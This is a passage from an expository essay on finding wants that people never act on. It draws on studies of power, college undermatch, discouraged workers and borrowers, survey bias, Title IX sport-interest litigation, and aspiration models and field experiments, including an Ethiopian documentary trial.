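His model case was Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana, which were equally dirty and had similar populations. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while US Steel had built and dominated Gary. Crenson argued that US Steel's reputation kept the issue from coming up without the company doing anything. One campaigner recalled that its executives would agree that pollution was terrible and then do nothing.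 Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

The comparison makes it harder to read the silence in Gary as consent, but the two towns may have differed in other ways. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which Crenson thought helped hold the issue back. Its residents may have worried that they would lose their jobs if the air was cleaned up, in which case they had weighed one want against another. Lukes concedes that his reading assumes pollution control would not cause unemployment. He also admits that Gary is an unusually easy case, because hardly anyone disputes that people would rather not be poisoned, while few would be as sure that people want a second food cart.

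For harder cases, Lukes suggests watching what people do when an opportunity appears. In India, lower castes often adopted the customs of higher ones to raise their position, although the caste system forbade this in theory. Their behavior casts doubt on the view, once held by observers, that the system reflected genuine agreement on unequal values. Someone could reply that people who try to rise within a hierarchy have accepted it. Lukes finds stronger evidence in the mass conversions of Untouchables to religions that preached equality. He calls such evidence indirect and never conclusive.

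James Scott objected that dominated people are constantly rebelling and hide it to survive, according to Lukes's own summary (2012). In Scott's view, they show agreement in public and voice their dissent in places such as religious ritual. He also argued that oppressed groups often act as if they had more power than they do. So researchers should not assume that deprivation always lowers people's estimate of their chance of success, because some people try against terrible odds.

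Scott applied the criticism to the Appalachian study, and Gaventa came to accept much of it. When he returned to the subject, he found dozens of examples of organising and resistance in the valley that had emerged since his research or that he had not observed at the time. Some attempts that seem to be missing have therefore taken place where the researcher did not look. Gaventa (2018), in *Power and Powerlessness in an Appalachian Valley – Revisited*, gives a recent example. In 2016, about 80% of voters in the valley's four counties chose Donald Trump, and many commentators explained the region by its votes. Yet over the previous forty years, two large community groups had grown there to fight destructive mining and unequal taxes.

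### Looking for missing attempts

Auditing a record therefore starts with deciding who could have tried and what counts as trying. College choice is a good test of this procedure because researchers know the abilities of many students who never applied.

Dillon and Smith used a national survey of Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Most of the survey's members were paid $75 to take a long aptitude test that had no bearing on their college applications. Dillon and Smith ranked students by their results on this test, and four-year colleges by a mix of entrance scores, rejection rates, teachers' salaries and teachers per student, weighting each college by its size. A student is undermatched if her percentile is more than 20 points above her college's. For example, a student at the 80th percentile would be well matched at Michigan State, at the 74th, but undermatched at Wayne State, at the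 36th.

About a quarter of students who started at a four-year college were undermatched by Dillon and Smith's definition. The College Board's *The CollegeKeys* used a different definition and put the figure at 40.9% for students who finished school in 2004. Many other definitions compare the college a student attends with the best one likely to admit her. Dillon and Smith object that selective colleges would need vastly more places for everyone to match under such a definition, while everyone could match under theirs without any college growing.

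The audit divides the number of attempts by the number of eligible people, because a count of attempts alone also reflects how many people could have tried. In the NBER's summary, *The Hidden Supply of High-Achieving, Low Income Students* (2013), Hoxby and Avery's eligible students are those in the class of 2008 who scored in the top tenth on a college entrance exam and had an average of A− or better. They estimate that 25,000 to 35,000 of these students came from low-income families, and the vast majority of that low-income group applied to no selective college.

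The denominator can leave out the people the audit is meant to find. Students who never sat the exam are missing from Hoxby and Avery's group, as they were from Michigan's scores before the state made its exam compulsory. Dillon and Smith avoid this gap by using a separate test, but their main analysis covers only people who started at a four-year college, so it leaves out anyone who wanted to go to college and never went. A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong. The invented towns B and C have the same low rate, but only B's is low because people want something and don't try to get it.

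An audit can compare people who face a barrier with similar people who don't. Hoxby and Avery compared poor and rich students with similar marks and found that they applied to colleges very differently. Courts sometimes make similar comparisons in discrimination cases. The method assumes that both groups would want the same things without the barrier, but those wants are what the audit is meant to find. Poor students may care more about staying near their families. Rich students may apply to famous colleges because their parents expect it, in which case their applications are a poor guide to what anyone wants.

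Hoxby and Avery also compared poor high achievers who apply to college as rich ones do with poor high achievers who apply to no selective college. Family income is low in both groups, so it explains less of the difference in where they apply. The second group tended to come from districts too small to support a selective public high school, and had few other high achievers around them. This fits the idea that they did not know selective colleges were an option or thought these colleges were closed to them, although families in such places may also differ in what they want.

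Dillon and Smith found that having a well-matched public college within 50 miles lowered a student's chance of undermatching by almost five percentage points. They also found that students who probably knew more about college, such as those from schools that sent many students there, were more likely to attend colleges ranked above their own ability. Informed students therefore seem to want the better college even when it is a stretch, which makes it more plausible that some undermatched students would want one too if they knew as much.

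The survey asked its youngest members where they had applied and what each college had decided, which separates students who never tried from those who tried and were refused. Of the undermatched students, 69% had applied to no well-matched college, and another 8% had applied to at least one but got into none. The remaining 23% got into a well-matched college and went elsewhere. In the published version of their paper, *Determinants of the Match between Student Ability and College Quality* (2017), Dillon and Smith reach the same general conclusion, that students' own decisions cause most of the mismatch and colleges' decisions cause little.

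A learner that relied on colleges' refusals would therefore find 8 of every 100 undermatched students and miss the 69 who never applied. But not all 69 had an unattempted want. Some chose a college for its engineering course, its religious life or its football team, or because their friends were going. Dillon and Smith can't observe those preferences, and they say a student they class as mismatched may have matched well in a broader sense.

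The 23 who turned down an offer are not a fair sample of what undermatched students want, because anyone who applied, got in and accepted is no longer undermatched. Some of the 23 may also have wanted to accept but found the price too high, and a few of the 8 might have gone elsewhere even with an offer. So in principle, the number who wanted a better-matched college and missed out could be anywhere from almost none to all 100. These figures show where attempts are missing, but a researcher needs other evidence to learn how many students wanted a better-matched college, such as what students did when a Michigan university guaranteed them free tuition.

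Refusal rates cannot replace this breakdown because they depend on who applies. Eleanor Dillon told ASU News, in *ASU research finds that when it comes to college choice, it pays to reach* (2016), that Arizona State University rejects very few applicants because it publishes its admissions threshold and students below it do not apply. A college could raise its rejection rate, and seem more selective, by recruiting extra applicants and rejecting all of them.

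**Some people leave partial attempts.** Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, two of the political scientists Lukes was answering, thought an investigator could observe excluded grievances "in their aborted form". For college choice, these might be a campus visit, a request for a fee waiver or a form that a student began and never sent. For a loan, they might be a question at the bank counter or an online search for interest rates. The point where people stop can show what deters them. If most sellers abandon the loan form at the page about guarantors, the bank has a good idea of what to change.

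A partial attempt takes less effort than a full one, so it is weaker evidence of a want. People look up interest rates out of curiosity or for a cousin, and people with only a slight interest will abandon a badly designed application form. Enquiries also come mostly from people who were close to trying. A seller who fears the inspector will not ask how to report him, and one who has never heard of business loans will not search for them. A lack of enquiries is therefore hardest to interpret where the barrier is highest, and researchers may have to ask people directly in those cases.

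## Asking people what they would want

A seller who never applied for a loan can still tell an interviewer whether she would like one. The bank's files for the invented towns B and C are identical, but 540 people in town B want a loan and have never applied. An interviewer who spoke to everybody could find them by asking whether they would like a loan. If the interviewer asked "Are you planning to apply for a loan?" instead, all 540 would truthfully answer no, because they don't think applying is worth the trouble for a one-in-twenty chance of getting one.

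### Wording the question

The interviewer wants to learn V in the attempt rule, p × V > c, so she fixes p and c in her question: "Suppose the bank lent to every seller who asked, on its usual terms, and applying cost you a day's takings. Would you apply?" This sets the believed chance, p, at 1 and the cost, c, at one day's takings. If people answer accurately, 600 say yes in town B and 60 in town C. If she then raises the cost to 15 days' takings, 60 say yes in each town. From the two questions she learns how many people want a loan and how many want one badly.

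An aspiration is what someone says they would want if it were possible, and an expectation is what they think will happen. An interviewer can easily ask about one and get an answer about the other. A seller who longs for a second cart but sees no way to get one will say no if asked, "Do you see yourself with a second cart in five years?" Another seller may expect to inherit her mother's stall and dread it. Interviewers therefore need to ask about aspirations and expectations separately. A seller who wants a cart, doesn't expect to get one and has done nothing about it probably has an unattempted want.

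The interviewer should also name the barrier the question sets aside. If the question says only "if you could", one seller may imagine a lower interest rate, another a kinder loan officer and a third a lottery win, so their answers can't be meaningfully combined. It is more useful to remove one barrier at a time. If a seller says no when the bank lends to everyone, but yes when she can also apply without facing the loan officer, her answers show that facing the officer is a barrier for her. Removing every barrier at once goes too far, since almost anyone would accept a loan they never had to repay.

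A survey should ask why people didn't try in a separate question, after the question about what they want. An open question such as "What stopped you?" lets people give several reasons, and it doesn't suggest a respectable answer the way "Did you stay away because you thought the bank would refuse you?" does.

Finally, a survey should make people consider what they would have to give up before they say yes. The National Center for Education Statistics' *User's Guide to Developing Student Interest Surveys Under Title IX* (2005) reviewed 52 questionnaires that American colleges had used to measure students' interest in sport. Fifteen of them described what joining a team involves, and several used the same warning that athletes usually practice 20 hours a week in season, train out of season, travel and miss some classes. The same passage mentioned scholarships and tutoring. A college learns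 more from a student who says yes after reading that than from one who ticks "interested in rowing".

The guide also warns that students asked to write in sports may leave out ones they don't think of, so a researcher who wants to know what people would like should probably show them a list. None of this wording helps with a seller who already hopes for nothing more than a better umbrella, because she will honestly answer no.

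### People who want a job and have stopped looking

The monthly US labour survey has long counted people who want a job but are not looking for one. Its unemployment figure is close to a record of failed job searches, because it covers only people who are available for work and, unless they are awaiting recall from a layoff, have looked for it in the past four weeks. But interviewers also ask people outside the labour force whether they want a job, and in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, 6.2 million did.

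Within this group, the Bureau classifies people as "marginally attached" to the labour force if they want a job, are available for one, and have looked in the past 12 months but not in the past four weeks. There were 1.8 million of them in December 2025. Discouraged workers are the marginally attached people who believe that no jobs are available for them. Their number fell from 651,000 in November 2025 to 468,000 in December.

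The last condition separates people who think they have little chance of finding work from those who stopped looking for some other reason, such as a sick parent. The 12-month condition requires an attempt, which is good evidence that the person meant it when they said they wanted work. But it also excludes anyone who gave up more than a year ago, and anyone who never looked because they thought it was hopeless. About 4.4 million of the 6.2 million people who wanted a job in December were not marginally attached. Some of them could not have started work, and some would probably turn down most jobs, since it is easy to tell a survey interviewer that you want one. Others may have given up so long ago that they are no longer counted as discouraged.

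This makes the trend hard to interpret. The number of discouraged workers falls when people find jobs or start looking again, but also when more than a year has passed since their last search. In December the marginally attached total barely changed while the discouraged total dropped by more than a quarter, so some people may have given the interviewer a different reason for not looking.

### Borrowers who expect a refusal

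Surveys of borrowers use a looser test. In the Survey of Consumer Finances, the Federal Reserve asks American households whether, in the past 12 months, they thought of applying for credit but changed their minds because they thought the lender might turn them down. Economists call those who say yes "discouraged borrowers". The definition includes people who have never applied for credit, such as the neighbour who never went to the bank, but it leaves out the seller who has never thought of borrowing. The question also combines the want, the barrier and the reason, so someone who decided against applying because she couldn't face asking her brother-in-law to be her guarantor would have to answer no.

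In *Do Firms Get the Financing They Want?*, Levenson and Willard (2000) used a survey of small American firms from the late 1980s and found that lenders had denied credit to 2.14% of firms, while another 4.22% had wanted credit but not applied because they expected a refusal. A learner with a complete record of the refusals would have found only about a third of the firms that went without credit. The figures are old, and Levenson and Willard treated the 6.36% total as an upper limit.

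Definitions of a discouraged borrower differ. *A Theory of Discouraged Borrowers* (Kon and Storey, 2003) counts only good firms that need finance and do not apply because they expect a refusal. That definition suits a bank that wants to know how much sound business it is losing, but it is too narrow for finding wants, since a seller with a hopeless business plan may want the loan just as much.

### Saying yes too easily

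People who answer a hypothetical question do not have to pay, and they tend to overstate what they would pay. Economists call this hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) covers 28 studies that measured both what people said they would pay for something and what they paid when the offer was real. Across 83 comparisons, the median ratio of the hypothetical amount to the real one was 1.35. The mean was 2.6 because a few comparisons had very high ratios.

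An overstatement of 35% can greatly distort a count of how many people would pay for a loan. If everyone in town B overstates by that much, the 540 sellers who value a loan at 10 days' takings answer as if they valued it at 13.5. When the interviewer sets the cost at 12, all 600 sellers say yes, although only 60 would really pay that. At a cost of 1 or 20, the bias makes no difference to the count. It is worth asking at several costs and distrusting any result that depends on just one of them.

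Dividing every answer by 1.35 would not reliably correct the bias, because the ratio varies so much. Asking people how sure they are has worked better in some studies. In *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias*, Blumenschein, Blomquist and colleagues (2008) offered people with diabetes a programme run by pharmacists, some hypothetically and some for real money. When they counted only the people who were "definitely sure" of their yes, the hypothetical answers matched the real purchases. Warning people about the bias beforehand did not produce this match.

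These checks all come from cases where researchers could make a real offer, and they usually can't offer deprived people what they lack. The test of certainty may also be unfair to them. A seller who has never borrowed might want the loan more than one who has, but still say "probably" because so much about it is unfamiliar to her, including what repayments feel like.

### Saying yes too rarely

People also hide wants, especially from anyone whose opinion matters to them. Bursztyn, Fujiwara and Pallais (2017), in *'Acting Wife'*, gave new students at an American business school a questionnaire that the careers office would use to place them in internships. Some students believed that only the careers office would see their answers, and others believed that their classmates would too. Single women who expected classmates to see their answers asked for $18,000 a year less, and said they would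 travel seven fewer days a month, than single women who didn't. The answers of men and of women in relationships showed no such difference. The single women played down their ambitions even though they had good reason to answer truthfully, since their internships depended on it.

Privacy can help people with something to fear say what they want, but it conflicts with asking them to back up a yes. The surest way to do that is to ask for a name, a deposit or a promise to turn up, and each of these makes the person easier to identify. Interviewers who insist on them lose the people with something to fear, but asking for none of them produces idle answers.

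### Interviews by machine

AI systems can now hold long interviews with thousands of people. Anthropic had its Claude model question 1,250 professionals about AI in their work (*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, 2025). The company later used the same tool to ask users of its chatbot what they hoped AI would do for them (*What 81,000 People Want from AI*, 2026).

Unlike a questionnaire, the model can follow up when someone mentions a wish by asking what has stopped them. Nobody has to guess the list of possible wishes beforehand. Some people may also tell a machine what they would not tell a neighbour conducting a survey, though others will wonder who reads the transcript.

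Everyone interviewed in the larger study already used Claude, so they had a device, an internet connection and some idea of what a chatbot could do for them. The people whose wants are hardest to find are less likely to have any of these, and interviewing ten times as many users would not reach them. An open question about hopes also doesn't specify how likely people are to get what they hope for or what they would have to give up for it, so the answers show what people wish for much better than how strongly they wish for it.

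The smaller study suggests a reason not to take people's accounts of themselves at face value. About 65% of participants described AI mainly as helping them do their work, and 35% as doing tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of actual conversations with Claude, the split was nearly even, at 47% and 49%. This isn't a clean test, because the two sets of figures cover different people, and the first counts people while the second counts tasks. But it suggests that people simplify or neaten their accounts even when talking to a patient interviewer.

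### Women's interest in college sport

American courts have argued for thirty years about what such answers prove. Title IX, a 1972 law, forbids sex discrimination in education programmes that receive federal money. Under 1979 government guidance, a college can show in any of three ways that it gives women a fair chance to play sport. It can offer places in proportion to enrolment, show a continuing record of adding places for women, or show that its present teams fully meet women's interests and abilities. A college that uses the third way has to show that few unmet wants exist.

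Brown University cut its funding for two women's teams and two men's teams in 1991. In 1993–94, women made up 51% of its undergraduates but 38% of its varsity athletes. Brown argued that women were less interested in sport. In *Cohen v. Brown University* (1996), the First Circuit majority viewed this argument "with great suspicion". The judges wrote that "interest and ability rarely develop in a vacuum" and that figures that seem to show women's lack of interest may only measure the discrimination that caused it. They held that even good evidence that women were currently less interested could not by itself justify giving them fewer places.

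Torruella (1996) dissented in *Cohen v. Brown*, asking how a college was supposed to show a lack of interest if judges would not believe surveys, which he called the best and perhaps the only way to do it. A college could survey its students in good faith and then learn in court that the results were irrelevant. He also thought the majority was inconsistent to accept statistics on how many women played but distrust statistics on how many wanted to.

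He has a point, because if every finding of low interest counts as a symptom of past discrimination, no finding could ever show that women don't want to play. But the majority had good reason to treat the two kinds of statistics differently. Participation figures directly showed how many places women had. Much of Brown's evidence on interest, as Torruella lists it, counted attempts, meaning how many women tried out for teams, joined clubs or had played in high school, and those numbers fall when people expect little from trying.

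Brown's telephone survey of 500 randomly chosen undergraduates was better evidence, because it reached women who had tried for nothing. From it, Brown concluded that women already had more than their share of places, relative to their share of the interested and qualified students. The word "qualified" lets past opportunity back in, since students mostly qualify by having played before. (The trial judge did not admit the poll as a full exhibit, but he let Brown's experts rely on it.)

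He also saw a problem that rewording the survey could not fix. The Women's Sports Foundation's *Foul Play* quotes his reasoning that Brown's coaches recruit most of the people who end up on its teams, so Brown's choice of teams determines which athletes are on campus to answer a survey. Polling applicants instead would not help much, because a keen player may not apply to a college without a team in her sport, and the survey would then leave her out of the count.

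The majority's theory also covers wants that never formed. If interest grows with opportunity, some women at Brown did not want to row but would have wanted to if they had grown up with boats. Even a perfect survey would record them as uninterested. Women's share of college athletes rose from 15% in 1971–72 to 44% in 2020–21, according to The Regulatory Review's *Federal Court Sidesteps Important Questions on Title IX Athletics* (2026). We would expect this rise whether opportunity created new wants or let women act on wants they already had.

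The First Circuit did not have to settle this in *Cohen* because Brown had cut successful teams that already had players. The court noted that the question would be harder when women asked for a team that had never existed.

### When no answer counted as no

In 2005, the Education Department let colleges settle that harder question with a survey. If the Department's model questionnaire showed too little interest to form a team, its Office for Civil Rights would investigate the college's compliance with the three-part test only on very persuasive evidence of unmet interest, such as the recent closure of a viable team.

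Many students do not answer surveys. The National Center for Education Statistics examined colleges' past surveys and found that only half of the colleges had reported enough to calculate a response rate. Those rates ranged from 8% to 70%. Colleges had generally treated students who did not reply as uninterested, and as far as the Center could tell, none had checked whether that was true.

The Center nevertheless judged it defensible to assume that silent students lacked interest if every student had an easy chance to reply, knew the survey's purpose, and knew how the college would interpret silence. It said a college could make students complete or actively skip the survey before they registered for classes, or could email everyone a link with a warning about how it would interpret silence. The Center accepted that few students might reply to the email, but said the other students' silence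 would still be "interpretable as a lack of interest".

Suppose a college emails 5,000 women about a sport that needs 20 players. Five hundred reply, and 8 of them want to play. If the college counts silence as a no, it has only 8 players and need not pursue the sport. If the silent women are half as interested as those who replied, another 36 want to play and the college has 44. Even if they are only a sixth as interested, it has its 20. The replies are the same in each case, so whether the college finds enough players depends on what it assumes about the women who didn't reply.

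Even with the warning, a student's silence doesn't mean no. Replying to an email is a small attempt, so the attempt rule applies to it. A reply takes only a few minutes, but a student who thinks hers has one chance in a thousand of producing a team may leave the email unread with the rest of the college's email, however much she would like to play.

The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights defended the policy in *Title IX Athletics* (2010), calling the model survey the best method available for this purpose. It preferred the survey to matching places to enrolment, which it feared would lead colleges to cut men's teams, and argued that female students can say for themselves whether sport interests them. That is a fair answer to anyone who would overrule what women say, but a much weaker defence of a rule about women who have said nothing. It also fits the compulsory survey, which the Commission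 particularly praised, better than the email.

The Women's Sports Foundation objected that men had never had to prove their interest. For men's teams, colleges hired a coach and the coach recruited players, and the Foundation knew of no college that had done the same for women and failed to fill the team. This suggests that colleges were asking the wrong people, though it does not show that the women already on campus wanted to play, since the players came from elsewhere.

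The Department withdrew the 2005 guidance in 2010 (Congressional Research Service, *Title IX, Sex Discrimination, and Intercollegiate Athletics*). Gerald Reynolds, the Commission's chairman, responded that the women's movement had been about making women "the shot-callers" in their own lives (Education Week, *Stiffer Title IX Policies Rolled Out by Ed. Dept*, 2010). Other critics of the withdrawal thought it would discourage students from expressing their opinions.

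### The riders of Kentucky

The University of Kentucky used the compulsory method. All undergraduates except seniors had to complete its annual survey before they could register for classes, and 70–80% of undergraduates did so, according to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Title IX's Three-Part Test for Athletic Participation Remains Enforceable in the Courts* (2026). Elizabeth Niblock, who had played varsity lacrosse at another university before she transferred, sued on behalf of women who wanted teams in equestrian, field hockey and lacrosse. On January 20, 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled for the university. Sutton (2026), in *Niblock v. University of Kentucky*, gives the 2023 survey results for the court:

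| Stage | Equestrian | Lacrosse | Field hockey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interested in a team | 244 | 136 | 60 |
| Thought they could compete at this level | 122 | not given | not given |
| Reported recruitment by a top-level team, or other credentials or skills | 44 | 19 | 13 |
| Met every requirement and accepted the rules | 11 | not given | not given |
| Left contact details | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Usual team size | 40 | 34 | 25 |

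The court had to decide whether enough women were both willing and able to compete. Someone looking for wants has to ask instead, at each step, whether the women who dropped out had real wants or had given idle answers.

The first number surely includes idle answers, because a student could claim the "serious interest" in competing that the university asked about with a click. Asking whether she could compete at Division I, the top level of college sport, then halved the group. This second question measures whether a student believes she is good enough, so along with fanciful riders it removes modest ones who may still want to ride.

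Counting only people with credentials cuts the 122 to 44. Credentials are a reasonable test of ability but a poor test of whether someone wants to ride, because earning them takes a horse, a coach and money for competitions. The 34 riders whom other universities had recruited had evidently tried for something and impressed someone, so they are unlikely to have answered idly. But they then enrolled at a university without a varsity riding team. They may have cared more about a course, a scholarship or living near home, though they could still want to ride at Kentucky.

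At this point 44 riders remained, more than the 40 on an average team. The next step left only the 11 who met the university's athletic requirements and agreed to follow its rules for athletes. Refusing the rules is evidence that someone doesn't want the place on those terms, but failing a requirement isn't evidence about what she wants. Sutton does not say how many of the other 33 dropped out for each reason, so the largest proportional loss in the equestrian figures is also the hardest to interpret.

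Niblock's lawyers objected to the last step, in which students had to let the athletics department see their names, calling it a false measure of interest and ability. The court replied in *Niblock v. University of Kentucky* that the university could reasonably doubt it could build a team from students who did not want the department to consider their information, and that it needed names to check anyone's ability. These are sensible points about forming a team, but the missing names are weaker evidence of what students wanted. Kentucky had no varsity lacrosse team and had not promised one, so a player might have seen little to gain from giving up her privacy. Still, none of the 19 credentialed lacrosse players left a name, and concern about privacy seems unlikely to explain every case.

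The dispute over names did not change whether there were enough players. Lacrosse was short with 19 and field hockey with 13 before anyone had to identify herself, and equestrian was short with 11. Counting the students who skipped the survey would not make up the difference. If they resembled those who answered, the number of riders would rise from 11 to about 15.

The court accepted that the survey alone could show enough interest in all three sports, but said it did not prove ability. "Surveys are not tryouts", Sutton wrote. The judges said that anonymous answers might help to persuade a court in another case, and that plaintiffs need not name every player. But the students had the burden of proof, and their other evidence was weak. Only three students willing and able to compete appeared in the trial testimony, one in equestrian and two in lacrosse. The coach of the equestrian club thought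 three of its members could ride at the top level, and its president thought "maybe" five.

Club membership is a doubtful guide to what serious players want, because a casual club may put them off. Niblock, who sued for a better team, had stayed out of the lacrosse club because it was less demanding than her high school team.

The students in *Niblock v. University of Kentucky* also argued that a new team could fill its places by recruiting, as other teams do. The court answered that the law concerns the interest and ability of students already enrolled. This does not address the trial judge's objection in *Cohen*, because a university without a riding team will always have fewer riders on campus to count.

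Kentucky could have learned more about wants by changing its last question, which asked students whether the department might consider their information. It could have promised to start a team if 40 eligible riders signed up, and told students that nobody would be committed otherwise. Each rider would then have had a better reason to give her name, and a refusal would have been stronger evidence that she didn't want to ride.

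## Wishes that have shrunk or never formed

A survey that asks people what they would want if the barrier were gone can find the seller who wants a loan but never applied. It will miss the seller whose hopes have shrunk from a shop to a better umbrella, because she will truthfully say no. The seller who has never thought of borrowing may also say no, or she may say yes to be polite, without any idea of what she would do with the money. To look for these missing wishes, a researcher has to know how wishes shrink or fail to form, then change something and see whether a wish appears.

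### Where aspirations come from

In *The Capacity to Aspire*, the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai (2004) argued that people's ideas of the future come from their culture, and that imagining a better one is a skill some people get to practise more than others. He described this skill as the ability to read "a map of a journey into the future". Richer people have used the map more often, because they can afford experiments that fail and know more people who have tried things. He wrote that the poor have "a more brittle horizon of aspirations".

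A shopkeeper's daughter has watched her mother sign a lease, lose money in the first year and recover, so she sees owning a shop as a series of steps. A cart seller's daughter may know just as well that shops exist, but she has never seen anyone get from a cart to a shop, so she wouldn't know what to do next to get one.

The economist Debraj Ray turned this into two measurable ideas in *Aspirations, Poverty and Economic Change* (2003), which developed comments he had made on Appadurai's paper. A person's aspirations window is the set of people whose lives she looks at when she forms her own goals, mostly people she sees as like herself. Her aspirations gap is the distance between the standard of living she aspires to and the one she has. Ray expects people to make little effort when the gap is very small or very large.

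Suppose a seller earns 10 and could earn 12 after a year of hard work. If everyone she can see earns 10, she has no gap to close. If she aspires to 13, the year's work closes two thirds of the gap. If the only richer person she can see is the bank manager, who earns 100, the same work closes 2 of the 90 between them, and she may reasonably decide not to bother.

The spread of incomes around her therefore matters. EDI's *Aspirations in Economics* (2019), a summary from the research programme Economic Development and Institutions, explains that people can act on their aspirations where incomes rise in many small steps from the poorest to the richest. In a polarised society, the poor stay where they are, because the gap between what they have and what they aspire to is too small if they don't look at the rich and too large if they do.

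A seller who compares herself with a bank manager would tell an interviewer that she would love to be rich but doesn't expect to be, so separate questions about aspirations and expectations would reveal her unmet wish. A seller who sees only other one-cart sellers would report no unmet wish.

In *Aspirations and Inequality*, Ray and Genicot add that individuals also influence the society that shapes their aspirations. People's aspirations affect how much they invest, which changes what they earn, and others see those earnings when forming their own aspirations. If one seller buys a second cart, her neighbours now see someone with two carts. This may encourage those who can nearly afford a second cart and dishearten those who are far behind. In *Aspirations and the Development Treadmill*, Ray (2016) makes the same point about whole economies, where fast growth can inspire or frustrate people.

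This link also limits how much a survey can prove. If a thousand sellers who all look at the same few lives say that one cart is enough, their answers are not independent, and together they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a thousand.

### The same tastes with lower aspirations

People with small wishes don't necessarily care less about money. In *Poverty and Aspirations Failure*, Dalton, Ghosal and Mani (2016) built a model in which rich and poor people have identical preferences and make the same mistake, yet the poor are more likely to end up with low aspirations.

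In the model, a person starts with wealth W₀ and chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. Her final wealth is W = (1 + e)W₀, so full effort doubles what she has. The same effort therefore produces less for a poor person, which stands in for her weaker contacts and lack of credit. Her satisfaction is

b(W) + v((W − g)/W) − c(e)

where b is the benefit of wealth, c is the cost of effort and g is the wealth she aspires to. The middle term, v, captures how she feels about beating or missing her aspiration, as a share of what she ends up with.

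People in the model end up aspiring to what they achieve, so g settles at W. When they choose how hard to work, they mistakenly treat g as fixed, although their effort will change it.

The effect can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the benefit of wealth, b, is ten times its square root, and a person makes either no effort or full effort, which doubles her wealth but lowers her satisfaction by 3. Let v(x) = 2x − 10x² be the satisfaction she gets from x, the gap between her final wealth and her aspiration, divided by her final wealth. If a seller aspires only to the wealth she already has, doubling it overshoots her aspiration, and v lowers her satisfaction by 1.5. A seller who aspires to double her wealth but makes no effort is disappointed, which lowers her satisfaction by 12.

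| Starting wealth | Benefit of doubling it, minus effort | If she aspires to what she has | If she aspires to double it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +5.3 | Tries | Tries |
| 1 | +1.1 | Stays put | Tries, and ends 1.1 better off |
| 0.25 | −0.9 | Stays put | Tries, and ends 0.9 worse off |

The seller with 4 tries even if her aspirations start low, because 5.3 is more than 1.5, and her aspirations then rise to match her success. The seller with 1 does not try, because 1.1 is less than 1.5, so her aspirations stay low even though she values wealth as much as the richer seller. A preference learner that read their aspirations as their wants would wrongly conclude that the poorer seller wants wealth less. Asking her about her chances wouldn't reveal the mistake, because in this model everyone who makes the effort succeeds.

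Dalton and colleagues call her situation a behavioural poverty trap, and raising her aspirations alone would free her from it. Higher aspirations would make the poorest seller work too, but only to avoid disappointment, and she would end up worse off, so she needs more wealth before higher aspirations can help her.

The middle row depends on the odd assumption that far exceeding a modest aspiration feels worse than just meeting it. Dalton and colleagues prove that if people instead enjoy every success beyond what they hoped for, nobody at any level of wealth is in a trap where higher aspirations alone would make them better off. The model also assumes equal preferences without testing for them. It does show that people with ordinary wants can have low aspirations, so a small wish is not proof that someone wants little.

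An Indian aid programme for the very poorest was part of the reason Dalton and colleagues suspected that something besides opportunity holds people back. The programme offered households assets and training, and 35.6% of them turned it down, although those who took part did better. But some of those who refused had heard rumours about the programme, and others had no time for livestock or did not want to look after it. These ordinary reasons can be explained without a theory of aspirations.

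### Films in rural Ethiopia

If people draw aspirations from others like themselves, showing them new examples should change what they aim for. *The Future in Mind* (Bernard, Dercon and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Doba, a mountainous district of Ethiopia where some villages could be reached only by camel. No household in the study owned a television when it began.

In 2010, Bernard and colleagues drew 18 households at random from each of 64 villages, 1,152 in all, and divided them by lottery into three groups. Couples in one group received tickets to four 15-minute documentaries about people from similar places who had escaped poverty, mostly by their own efforts. The films featured people such as a flour trader called Teyiba and a farmer who planned and saved for three years to buy a water pump. The second group watched an Ethiopian comedy about rural life, and the third watched nothing.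 Only 2% of people missed their screening or went to the wrong one. Interviewers who did not know each household's group returned after six months and after five years, when they reached 96% of the households.

The villagers already had wishes. The median income they said they would like was about $4,500 a year, adjusted for local prices, and the median gap between that and what they had was 58% of it. The richest third aspired to about one and a half times as much income as the poorest third. (Averages were far higher, because a few people named enormous sums. Bernard and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Fruttero, Muller and Calvo-González which found that questions about what people would like, with no limits attached, tend to get high answers.)

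Five years after a single hour of film, the documentary group differed from the group that saw nothing in several ways:

- Each spouse worked about 28 minutes more a day.
- Households spent 36% more on schooling, and the number of 16- to 20-year-olds per household who had finished primary school was 0.16 instead of 0.07.
- They owned 29% more in durable goods such as phones and furniture, and went short of food for about ten fewer days a year.
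- Their aspirations were higher by 0.12 standard deviations and their expectations by 0.21.

These are modest changes from a low base. The extra school spending came to about $7 a year. Food consumption, savings, the area of land farmed and self-reported happiness did not rise.

The lottery and the low dropout make it likely that the films caused the changes, but it is less clear that they did so by raising aspirations. The effect on aspirations was small and uncertain straight after the screening and clearest at five years. People may have started to invest, seen it pay off and only then aspired to more. Bernard and colleagues tested other explanations and found no lasting change in patience, attitudes to risk or belief in one's control over events, though belief in control had risen slightly at six months. They conclude that aspirations are the most plausible cause but that they can't prove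 it. Almost all the results also rest on what households reported. The comedy group reported half an hour less leisure a day than the group that saw nothing, and it is hard to see how the comedy could have caused this.

One null result fits poorly with Ray's theory. Bernard and colleagues compared viewers' neighbours who had not seen the films with people in ten villages that had no screenings, and found little sign that the neighbours had adopted the new aspirations. The viewers themselves had always lived beside better-off households who worked longer hours and kept more livestock, and had not copied them. Living near an example is evidently not enough to bring it into someone's aspirations window. A film may succeed where a prosperous neighbour does not because it follows one person from poverty through each setback, while the neighbour's early struggles are out of sight.

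After five years, Bernard and colleagues found no difference in the films' effect between households above and below the median in assets, although in one exploratory comparison the poorest third's aspirations and expectations rose less than the middle third's. These results mostly do not support an early analysis of the six-month data, cited by Dalton and colleagues, which found that only people who began with above-median assets or aspirations had raised their aspirations. That finding would have meant that films do not work for the people whose wishes have shrunk most.

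### Women at the head of Indian villages

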